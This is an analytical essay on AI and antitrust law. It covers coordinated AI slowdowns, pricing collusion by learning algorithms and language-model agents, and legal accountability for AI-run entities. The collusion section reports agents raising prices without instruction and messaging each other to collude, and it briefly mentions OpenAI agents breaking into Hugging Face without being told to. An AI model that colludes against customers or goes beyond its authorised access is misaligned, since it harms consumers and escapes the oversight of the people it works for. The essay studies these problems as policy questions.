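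Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports that other leaders agreed within nine hours. Musk, whose SpaceX also develops AI, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was right but the details needed work. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman also promised to bring in outside evaluators.

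### The request for protection from antitrust law

Amodei wanted the government to host the companies' discussions or at least permit them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. Some senators had already tried to put a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

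AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration accused them of seeking a lasting advantage that would keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits. Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, the proposal was probably a bid to capture their regulators.

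### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that the companies agreed, largely through the public statements of 12 September, to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, which leaves subscribers with less for their money. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking for regulation or even for an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argued that private agreements between profit-seeking companies were a dangerous way to manage AI safety.

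The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and public approval of an essay is weak evidence of one. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough to support such a suit without facts suggesting that they agreed. Musk expressed an opinion and promised nothing. Amodei had also written that some coordination would need government support, which suggests that he didn't think the companies had already settled it. Private messages between the companies could provide stronger evidence of an agreement, but the plaintiffs would still need to show that it slowed progress and made the subscription less valuable.

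At the beginning of October, the case was still at an early stage and the court had not yet certified a class (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). The lawsuit may discourage cooperation even if it fails. Winning plaintiffs in antitrust cases can collect three times their losses, and the four plaintiffs in this case want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

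### Safety measure or cartel

Supporters of an antitrust exemption argue that a developer that slows down alone may lose customers to a less careful one, so it has reason to keep going even if it would prefer everyone to slow down. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds that the possibility of an antitrust suit can deter companies from useful cooperation that a court would have allowed. If a slowdown gave safety research another year or two, as Amodei hopes, subscribers would lose some convenience and everyone might be safer.

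Critics think the industry is asking for permission to stop competing. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that Anthropic had faced similar suspicions in June, when Amodei called for mandatory testing.

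The suspicion has good historical grounds. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay those controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. In both cases, the engineers also had legitimate reasons to meet.

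Whether a coordinated slowdown would protect the leading developers from competition depends on which companies the restrictions cover. If only the leaders slowed down, competitors outside the agreement could catch up. Amodei accepts this about China and says that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. But if the leaders also obtained rules that small companies couldn't afford to follow, they would keep their lead and save money on the race. An antitrust waiver for conversations about safety is therefore a much smaller request than an exemption for a coordinated slowdown, though people often treat the two as the same in public debate.

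### Cooperation that is probably lawful already

Felstead examines the antitrust risks of four ways to pause development described in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. A company that pauses on its own faces little risk, because section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. A contract between competitors to pause is legally risky, because courts normally condemn agreements to restrict output without weighing their benefits. Pausing because a law required it would not violate antitrust law.

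It is uncertain how antitrust law would treat a shared auditor. Each developer would promise the auditor to pause if its own model or a competitor's failed a test. The developers would sign no contract with each other, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Felstead thinks a court might weigh the arrangement's benefits against its harm if the auditor were independent and used objective tests, but the developers could still lose.

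The table applies this analysis, together with general antitrust principles, to the main proposals.

| What AI developers might do | Probable position under US law |
| --- | --- |
| One developer slows down by itself | Lawful |
| Several ask Congress for limits or an exemption | Lawful |
| They test each other's models or share safety methods and incident reports | Usually lawful if they don't exchange prices or release plans |
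| They use the same evaluator, but each decides how to respond | Usually lawful |
| One developer's failed test obliges all of them to pause | Uncertain |
| They agree to limit how fast their models improve | Probably illegal |
| They all pause because a law requires it | Lawful |

OpenAI and Anthropic have already tried one form of cooperation that carries little antitrust risk, testing each other's public models in 2025. Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators is also low-risk if each company hires its own and makes its own decisions. Joint lobbying is lawful because the Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that companies may campaign together for laws that harm their competitors. Antitrust law therefore does not restrict much of Zingales's loop.

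In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether agreements to slow AI for safety needed special protection. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance, for example through a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. A favorable letter would make a government challenge less likely, but it wouldn't prevent a private suit like the subscribers'.

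One expert doubted that courts could weigh safety against lost competition, because of a 1978 Supreme Court case about a professional society that forbade engineers to bid against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider this defence, because Congress had already chosen competition and only Congress could decide that competition was too dangerous in some industry. Developers who agreed to limit how fast they build AI would have to explain why their argument was different.

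### Why the law makes restraint difficult

Suppose two developers each value the outcome at 3 if both slow down and at 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2. In this prisoner's dilemma, a binding agreement to slow down could get each of them 3.

Two companies fixing prices are in the same position. Both would earn more by keeping prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the other. Competition law deliberately keeps them from making a binding agreement, because customers benefit when companies undercut each other. With dangerous AI, people outside the agreement might benefit if the developers could keep to it. But the developers would prefer the agreement in either case, so a court can't tell a safety measure from a cartel by asking whether they gain from it.

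The ban on collusion therefore obstructs one of the few ways AI developers could limit their own growth in power. Removing the ban would create a different danger, because a handful of companies would decide together how fast the technology advanced and whom to admit to the agreement. A government could reduce that danger by approving the terms and checking compliance. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 might already provide a way to do this. It lets the president authorise voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. Officials used it during the Covid-19 pandemic so that medical suppliers could coordinate. Using the act to slow AI would require a president who wanted that, and Trump has rejected the idea.

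## Whether coordination between AI agents counts as an illegal agreement

The subscribers suing over the alleged AI slowdown can name the executives involved and the day they spoke. But pricing software can lead rival sellers to charge as much as a cartel would, even if nobody at the companies has ever been in contact. Customers lose just as much, yet section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only if there was an agreement.

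### Why the law requires an agreement

An agreement under section 1 needn't be written or spoken, but a plaintiff has to show more than rivals charging the same price. Petrol stations on the same road pay similar wholesale prices and can read each other's signs, so their prices will move together even if they compete hard.

Sellers may also keep prices high because each expects the others to match any cut. Economists call this tacit collusion, and the Supreme Court said in 1993 that it is not in itself unlawful. Donald Turner gave the best-known reason in *The Definition of Agreement Under the Sherman Act* (1962). A seller who considers its rivals' likely reactions is behaving sensibly, and it is hard to see what a court could order it to do instead. The seller can't ignore its rivals, and a judge who told it to charge less would become a price regulator.

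Richard Posner disagreed in *Oligopoly and the Antitrust Laws* (1969), arguing that a seller who raises its price in the hope that others will follow is making them an offer, which they accept by following. But in 2015, as an appeals judge, he ruled for four mobile carriers accused of fixing the price of text messages. He found that the customers hadn't proved an agreement, even though one carrier's employee had called a price increase "colusive" in an email.

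An agreement between people to fix prices is illegal whether or not they use software to carry it out. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with competitors. He had written code to carry out their agreement.

### How two sellers can keep prices high without talking

Suppose two petrol stations face each other on a remote road. Every week, each station charges either a high or a low price. The table gives one station's weekly profit.

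| | The other charges the high price | The other charges the low price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This station charges the high price | $2,000 | $500 |
| This station charges the low price | $3,000 | $1,000 |

If the two stations met only once, they would be in the same prisoner's dilemma as the AI developers, and each would charge the low price and earn $1,000. But they meet every week. If each starts with the high price and switches to the low price for good once the other cuts, a station that cuts gains $1,000 in the first week and loses $1,000 in every later week.

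Let δ be what a dollar due next week is worth today. Keeping the high price forever is worth 2,000 / (1 − δ), and cutting is worth 3,000 + 1,000δ / (1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good when

δ ≥ (3,000 − 2,000) / (3,000 − 1,000) = 0.5.

Hardly any business values next week's dollar at less than 50 cents, so the threat is easily strong enough. A milder threat of only two weeks of low prices would also work. A seller that cut its price would gain $1,000 and lose 1,000δ + 1,000δ², so it would be worse off overall when δ is above about 0.62.

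How quickly a rival responds matters more here than how patient the stations are. A station that cuts its price earns an extra $4,000 if its rival takes four weeks to respond, but almost nothing if the rival's software matches the cut within an hour. So even simple software can make high prices easier to sustain. The game doesn't explain how two strangers would settle on the high price, which is what the experiments test.

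### Learning algorithms and German petrol stations

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates. Each entry estimates the long-run profit from charging a particular price after particular recent prices. After every round, the program updates one entry:

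new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the situation that follows)

Here α sets how much the latest result counts. The last term lets a program learn to avoid a price war. If cutting the price leads to a situation in which every option is poor, the estimated value of cutting gradually falls too.

The programs mostly chose the price they estimated to be best but sometimes experimented. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate. Their prices settled somewhat below the monopoly price and well above the competitive one. If one program cut its price, the other punished it by charging less for a while and then gradually returned to the high price, much as in the milder version of the petrol-station game. Collusion was weaker with more sellers but still substantial with three or four.

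However, the learning typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds, and a station that changed its price every hour would need over eleven years to complete the first hundred thousand. Prices began to rise much sooner than that, but the result still showed little about real firms.

Evidence from real firms came from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had no list of the stations that used it, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Stations might have adopted the software because their local market was already changing. To allow for this, the researchers relied on adoption decisions made at the brands' headquarters.

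Assad and her co-authors found in a 2020 working paper that adopting pricing software raised gas stations' margins by 9 percent, but only where a station had competitors. In places with two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28 percent if both did. This pattern is hard to explain if the software just got better at judging what drivers would pay, because stations without competitors would have gained from that too.

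The data can't show how the prices rose. The programs may have learned to avoid price wars, as in the simulations. But two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), note in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that a software vendor could instead become the hub of a collusive arrangement among its customers. Lawyers would treat these two explanations very differently.

### Experiments with language models

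Language models can set prices in a market without years of practice in it. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales, and wrote notes to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating with the competitor or punishing it.

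Prices rose above the competitive level under both sets of instructions, each tested in 21 runs. One set told agents to avoid anything that undermined profitability, and the other reminded them that a lower price usually sells more. Agents given the first set charged more and earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. The researchers also went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the agent's next price by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup, so plans to avoid price wars were probably part of the cause of the high prices. When the researchers repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

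A shopkeeper could therefore unknowingly raise prices by choosing one harmless-looking instruction over another. Asking the model wouldn't reveal this risk. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them into collusion, the reply was no.

Later experiments have produced conflicting results on how easily this happens. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied who competed with whom.

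| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that cares only about current profit | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These results suggest that ordinary differences between firms will often bring down high prices, although a difference in model size did not. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents cooperated in another way, by dividing up a market with several products.

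*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) is less reassuring about differences between firms, because it found that mixing models from different developers didn't by itself reduce collusion. The study put four sellers in each market and used cheap models from four developers. Sellers in all-Claude markets captured 79 percent of the extra profit a monopoly would bring, compared with 72 percent in all-Gemini markets and 24 percent in all-DeepSeek markets. Sellers in all-GPT markets captured none, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level.

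Economic theory predicts that high prices are harder to sustain with more sellers, though four can still sustain them if they are patient enough. In Lee's market, a seller earns 0.20 per round at the monopoly price, 0.34 if it alone cuts to 1.50, and 0.08 under full competition. If that cut ended the high prices for good, δ would have to be at least (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.34 − 0.08), or about 0.54, by the petrol-station formula.

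Lee also found that the model that pulled prices up usually earned less than rivals that undercut it by a few cents. A court that blamed the price leader would therefore often blame a seller that gained little.

The way a firm connects a model to its market also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents could keep prices high when they chose a new price every round and saw their rivals' past prices. Agents that worked from occasional summaries of their own profits moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. A regulator who examined only the model and its instructions could therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

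The most important criticism is that high prices don't prove collusion, because the agents may just be bad at pricing. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10 percent, and compared the rival's reaction with its behavior in the original. Most models that had received instructions but no special training didn't punish the cut. Some priced differently when only the currency unit changed, which suggests confusion rather than strategy. GPT-5.2 did match price cuts, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

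Tran and Yu also trained small models against different rivals and then paired each model with a copy of itself. Models trained against a rival that copied their last price learned to keep prices high but never to respond to a price cut. Models trained against a rival that often undercut them learned to match its cuts. The two kinds of pair could charge the same prices and earn the same profits, so nobody could have told them apart by their prices. Only the second kind ever punished a cut enough to make it unprofitable, and it did so in four of nine training runs.

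In most of this research the agents couldn't send each other messages. Fish and colleagues mention a test by the company Andon Labs in which agents could message each other and did so to collude. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also worked together without being told to. If two firms' pricing agents exchanged promises, that would be much closer to an ordinary agreement. Under a uniform law in force in nearly every US state, programs can form a binding contract even if no human reviewed it. It is unclear whether judges would apply the same idea in antitrust cases, and a criminal case would also require proof of intent.

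### RealPage and the state laws

In the leading American case, the company in the middle was RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to the government, competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their leases, and the software used the pooled data to push rents up. The landlords didn't need to talk to one another, because each had a contract with RealPage and allegedly knew what the others were doing.

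Courts have accepted this kind of case since 1939, when the Supreme Court ruled against eight film distributors. A cinema chain had sent them all a letter demanding higher ticket prices, and each could see from the letter that the other seven had received it. The Court inferred an agreement because the distributors knew this and went along with the plan.

Renters began suing RealPage and about fifty large landlords in late 2022, and the Justice Department followed in August 2024. The department settled with RealPage in November 2025, and a judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid the government no damages. It must stop using competitors' current private data to set rents, and any private data it uses to train its models must be at least a year old. It also accepted a monitor for three years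 (Reuters, 2025, *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting*). In October 2026, a court approved settlements of nearly $360 million for the renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

Other claims continue. Several states argue that the Justice Department's deal with RealPage doesn't affect their cases (Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). A judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date in the District of Columbia's suit (Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

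A critic in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* said the federal settlement gave permission for algorithmic price-fixing. The law firm Taft, which has an interest in reassuring landlords, reached a similar conclusion in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* and told them to carry on mostly as before. Both probably understate the value of cutting off private data. But the language models in the experiments raised prices using only their rivals' visible prices and their own sales. A landlord's AI agent that read advertised rents online could do the same without breaking any of the rules RealPage accepted.

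A shared vendor isn't enough to prove an agreement either. In 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by customers against Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software. The customers no longer argued that the hotels had agreed with one another, and the court held that each hotel's separate contract with the vendor didn't restrain trade.

Some states have gone further than federal law:

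- New York has, since December 2025, forbidden landlords to set rents on the advice of software that collects and analyses data from several landlords. A landlord who does this knowingly or recklessly is treated as having made an illegal agreement, and RealPage has sued to block the law as a restriction on speech.
- California's law took effect in January 2026 and covers every industry. It forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or pressuring others to adopt the prices it recommends. It also makes it easier for a plaintiff to get past the first stage of a lawsuit.
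- Colorado's legislature passed a ban on rent-setting software, but the governor vetoed it in May 2025, partly because he thought such software had legitimate uses.

New York's law comes closest to dropping the agreement requirement, but only for rents. California's law covers software that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data. That might include a chatbot that rival shops consult separately, but a plaintiff would still have to prove a conspiracy unless someone applied pressure.

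### Many copies of one model

Suppose a thousand competing shops all let the same AI model set their prices. Each shop has its own owner, bank account and customers, but a single update from the model's developer could change prices in all of them overnight.

The rule Crane cites, that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary can't conspire with each other, comes from the Supreme Court's 1984 *Copperweld* decision. The Court compared the two companies to a team of horses with a single driver. In 2010 the Court refused to extend the rule to the National Football League's teams, which had licensed their logos jointly. The teams cooperated closely, but they had separate owners and interests, and their arrangement deprived the market of "independent centers of decisionmaking".

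The thousand shops also have separate owners, so the law would regard them as capable of conspiring, but no shop communicated with another or knew what the others had chosen. If a court looked at the model instead of the owners, it would find something like the single driver in *Copperweld*, and a single actor can't conspire with itself. There is no agreement to condemn on either view, even though the market has lost its independent centres of decision-making.

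A plaintiff might try to treat the developer as a hub, like RealPage. This would work if the developer had advertised the model to shops as a way to keep prices up. But a general-purpose model normally comes with a contract with no terms about prices, and customers also use it for other tasks, such as writing emails, so nobody has invited them to join a scheme.

Copies might not need the threat of a price war to keep prices high. Suppose identical copies run the two petrol stations and know it. If each copy expects the other to reason exactly as it does, it may conclude that they will both choose the same price. It would then compare the $2,000 it earns if both charge the high price with the $1,000 it earns if both charge the low one, and ignore the $3,000 it could earn by undercutting. Decision theorists disagree about whether that reasoning is sound. If copies did reason that way, they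 could charge the high price even in a market that opened for a single week.

So far there is little sign that AI agents collude more when they run on the same model. Lee reports that in *Institutional AI* (2026), pairs of the same model colluded about as much as pairs of different models, and his own markets with a mix of models weren't reliably more competitive than those with a single model. But Lee used cheap models with reasoning set to a minimum, and didn't tell them whom they were competing with. Stronger models that recognised their own copies might behave differently.

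*Copperweld* has a clearer effect when all the copies belong to one owner. A thousand independent taxi drivers commit a crime if they agree on a fare, but a company that owns a thousand self-driving taxis can set one fare for all of them, divide the city among them and decide how many are on the road. Only merger control and monopolization law would constrain it, and neither restricts honest growth. So as AI agents replace independent contractors and small suppliers, section 1 will apply to less of the economy, even if everyone obeys it.

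### Judging prices or software instead

Several scholars would drop the requirement to prove an agreement. Louis Kaplow argued in *Competition Policy and Price Fixing* (2013) that the law should test directly whether competitors are coordinating to keep prices high. Keppo and colleagues favour a similar test for AI, based on outcomes, because high prices hurt customers whatever happens inside the model and because they think no other test is practical at present.

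But a judge would need to know what the competitive price was. In the experiments, the researchers knew because they had written the demand formula. In a real market, a price may be high because costs have risen, the product is good or supplies are short. A test based on price alone would also treat sellers inconsistently. US law lets a lawful monopolist charge as much as it likes, but two sellers who separately arrived at the same price could be punished.

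*Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), by Joseph Harrington, proposes banning pricing programs that keep prices high by rewarding and punishing rivals. Officials could test a program by feeding it different prices. Nobody can rerun an executive's decision to see what she would have done if a competitor had cut its price, but Tran and Yu did almost exactly that with AI agents. In this respect, tacit collusion may be easier to prove between programs than between people.

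Punishment is hard to identify because sellers also match a competitor's price cuts in ordinary competition. In Tran and Yu's pricing game, a seller that cared only about current profit would respond to a rival's price cut by lowering its own price 29 to 44 percent as much, so they counted only larger responses as punishment. In a real market, officials would have to estimate that figure. If their estimate was too low, a shop that matched its rival's prices to keep its customers could be breaking the law, and cautious shops might stop matching.

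Stricter rules could also deprive customers of some of the benefits of pricing software. Fisher (2025), of the American Antitrust Institute, sets out supporters' arguments for it. There is some evidence that rent-setting software makes rents fall faster in a downturn, and in some models, better forecasts tempt cartel members to cheat. These benefits are a good reason not to ban pricing software outright, but they don't justify allowing software that punishes discounts.

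The FTC might not need a new law, because it can act against "unfair methods of competition" without proving an agreement. It tried to use this power against four makers of petrol additives whose separate business practices made it easier to keep prices uniform. In 1984 an appeals court overturned the FTC's order, mainly because the FTC had shown neither an agreement nor any bad purpose. The court also wanted companies to be able to tell in advance what was legal.

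Requiring a firm to change only its pricing agent's instructions probably wouldn't be enough. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* found that forbidding collusion in the prompt didn't reduce it, whereas outside enforcement did. A fairer rule might make a firm liable only if it kept using an agent after tests had shown that the agent punished price cuts. The firm would have had a warning, and officials wouldn't have to guess at its intentions. But firms would then have a reason not to test their agents, so the law would have to require testing. Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, said in a 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He already expects companies to understand their pricing technology.

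## Whether the law can identify who is behind an AI-run entity

Holding a company responsible for its model works only if officials can find the company and somebody there can change what the model does. With an AI-run entity, either condition might fail.

### What each check has to name

Checks on power need some combination of a legal person (a human or an organisation that can own property and appear in court), an owner, a decision-maker with a particular intention, and assets that a court or agency can reach.

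| Check | What officials or voters have to name |
| --- | --- |
| Merger review | The companies in the deal and whoever controls them |
| Monopolization law | A legal person with monopoly power, and conduct that a court can call wilful |
| Price-fixing law | At least two separate parties to an agreement |
| Lobbying and donation rules | An individual lobbyist or a donor |
| Asset freezes | A person or group, and property in which it has an interest |
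| Criminal law | Usually someone who intended the act, and someone to punish |
| Backlash | A target that the public recognises |

A registered company is a legal person no matter who or what makes its decisions. A court can fine it, block its merger or order it to sell a business without asking whether a human chose the strategy. So courts can readily enforce much of the law against an AI-run company that stays registered and keeps its money in a bank.

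Intention is harder to establish. US courts normally infer a company's intentions from those of its employees and other human agents. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), Mihailis Diamantis pointed out that a company can therefore escape liability for some offences by giving the work to an algorithm, because no employee has the guilty state of mind. He would treat the algorithm as part of the company's mind. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that courts should judge AI systems by objective standards of conduct, without having to find an intention, and hold the people and companies that use them responsible. The liability gap matters most for crimes such as fraud and bribery, and less for monopolization, since courts already infer wilfulness largely from what a firm did.

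### Registers of beneficial owners

A beneficial owner is the human being who ultimately owns or controls a legal entity, and company registrations often don't name one. The law professor Lynn LoPucki explains in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that Delaware's registry may list only an incorporator, an agent who receives legal papers and perhaps a director, none of whom needs to know who the owner is.

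International standards require firms that set up companies for customers to verify those customers' identities. Researchers led by J. C. Sharman tested compliance by sending 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 of these firms in 181 countries. LoPucki reports that almost half of the firms didn't ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents.

When LoPucki wrote, Congress had been considering a national register for almost a decade, and one forecast had given an earlier bill a 1 percent chance of passing. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021. From 2024, about 32 million companies were supposed to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who owned at least a quarter of them or substantially controlled them.

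In March 2025, when the beneficial ownership register had barely started, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, leaving only about 20,000 foreign ones under the rule, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. The exemption became permanent in August 2026. FinCEN will also delete the information that Americans had already filed, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change would relieve millions of law-abiding business owners without compromising national security. States can still require disclosure. New York has done so since January 2026, but only for foreign limited liability companies registered to do business there,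 as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke notes.

These numbers may overstate what the United States lost. The public could never search the register, and a dishonest owner could have filed a false name. Banks also generally identify a company's owners when the company first opens an account. But an investigator who starts with only a company's name must now work out which bank to ask.

European Union countries have had to keep registers of company owners since a 2015 directive. A later directive opened them to the public, but in November 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that general access violated the owners' privacy. Under rules that member states had to adopt by July 2026, journalists, campaign groups and others can get access if they show a legitimate interest. If a company has no identifiable owner, European law requires it to name its senior managers instead, on the assumption that those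 managers are human.

A perfect register would solve only part of the problem. It would lead officials to someone who owns 30 percent of an AI-run company but has never read its agents' instructions. A court can still threaten that person with a penalty if the company doesn't change, but they may not know how to change it.

### Whether a company can have no human member

Since 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law already lets software run a company without any human owner. His argument mainly concerns the limited liability company, or LLC, whose internal rules come largely from a private contract called the operating agreement. That contract can commit the company to doing whatever a piece of software decides. If the company can also continue after its last member (owner) leaves, the software gains most of the practical powers of a legal person, including the ability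 to own property, make contracts and sue.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer disputed this in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). According to Bayern, Scherer relied on statutes that define an LLC as an organisation of one or more persons. He also thought that courts would reject a result so far from what legislators intended.

In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern replied that a definition at the start of a statute doesn't override the detailed rules that follow. Several states' rules explicitly allow a company to exist for a time without members. Virginia, for example, lets people form an LLC before it has members, which is convenient for lawyers who want companies ready for future clients. Even a dissolved company still legally exists while someone settles its affairs, which can take years.

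Bayern's reading of the statutes' wording seems stronger. But those rules were meant for short gaps in ownership at ordinary businesses, and a judge facing a harmful company with no owner would have good reason to say so. Bayern accepts that the state could also try to dissolve such a company. No court appears to have decided the question. It is also narrower for corporations, because the law requires their managers to be natural persons. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* explains this requirement and argues for changing it.

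Bayern's more important point is that requiring a human member might achieve very little. In a short article for an Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) asks whether a company with no members differs from one with thousands who can act only if they all agree. Both would leave the software in charge. A rule requiring a named human would therefore also need to require that this person have some real power over the company.

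LoPucki accepted Bayern's reading of the law and found it alarming. He expected algorithmic entities, his term for legal entities with no human controllers, to do best in crime, because they have no bodies to imprison and no fear of being caught. They could also spend money on elections under *Citizens United*, perhaps to defeat the laws that would restrict them. In his view four legal changes are necessary:

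- direct regulation of how developers program advanced AI
- a ban on algorithms controlling legal entities
- disclosure of every entity's beneficial owners
- international tracing of money in real time

He doubted that governments would act soon enough. States earn fees by registering companies, so they compete to offer rules that founders like. For a company's internal affairs, American courts apply the law of the state where it was formed, so a company that disliked one state's ban could form in another. Several state legislatures have since changed their company law to accommodate businesses run by code (Reyes 2021), which gives little reason for optimism.

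LoPucki probably overstated how hard AI-run entities would be to punish. An AI system that pursues a goal needs money and computing power, and a court can restrain it by taking those away, whether or not it feels anything. His concern about concealment is stronger, particularly now that American companies no longer report their owners.

### Ooki DAO

Two American cases show how courts deal with software that seems to have nobody in charge. Until August 2021 a company called bZeroX ran a service that let people bet on cryptocurrency prices. It then transferred control to what became Ooki DAO. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that coordinates through software and whose members typically vote with digital tokens. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates such betting, alleged that the founders expected the transfer to put the service beyond the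 regulator's reach.

The CFTC sued Ooki DAO in September 2022 but could find nobody to accept the legal papers. With the court's permission, it posted them in the help chat box on the DAO's website and in an online forum, as Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* describes. Judge William Orrick found that the DAO was an unincorporated association, which the relevant statute counts as a person. Nobody came to defend it, and in June 2023 he imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the website shut down (*Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO*, US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023).

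The case took less than nine months, so the lack of a registered company gave the DAO little protection. But only outside groups argued the DAO's side, and Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* points out that a default judgment has limited force as a precedent. Orrick was also able to find an association because human token holders had voted on how to run the service. It is unclear who the association's members would have been if AI agents had held all the tokens.

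Orrick's remedy may be more useful than his definition. He thought closing the website might be the only way to make his order against further violations effective. A court that can't find the people behind a service can still give orders to the companies that host it, and an AI-run entity would also depend on such companies.

### Tornado Cash

The Tornado Cash case had the opposite outcome because even the software's creators could no longer control it. They had put a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, a public record of transactions kept by many computers. The programs pooled users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders couldn't match deposits with withdrawals. In 2020 more than 1,100 people took part in a procedure that made at least twenty of the programs permanently impossible to change or delete. North Korean hackers later used Tornado Cash to launder stolen money, and the Treasury's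 sanctions office added it to the sanctions list in August 2022.

Six users of Tornado Cash sued over the sanctions on it, including one who had used it to donate privately to Ukraine's defence. A federal appeals court ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). The sanctions statute lets the government block property, and Judge Don Willett reasoned that property must be something a person can own. Nobody could alter the programs at issue or exclude anyone from using them, so nobody owned them. He also noted that they had kept working despite the sanctions, even for North Koreans.

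The decision left Congress free to update the law, and it covered only the programs that nobody could change. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* suggests that the reasoning wouldn't protect a DAO that kept some control over its software. The decision also didn't protect the people who wrote the code. A Dutch court had already convicted one developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it couldn't agree on two other, more serious charges.

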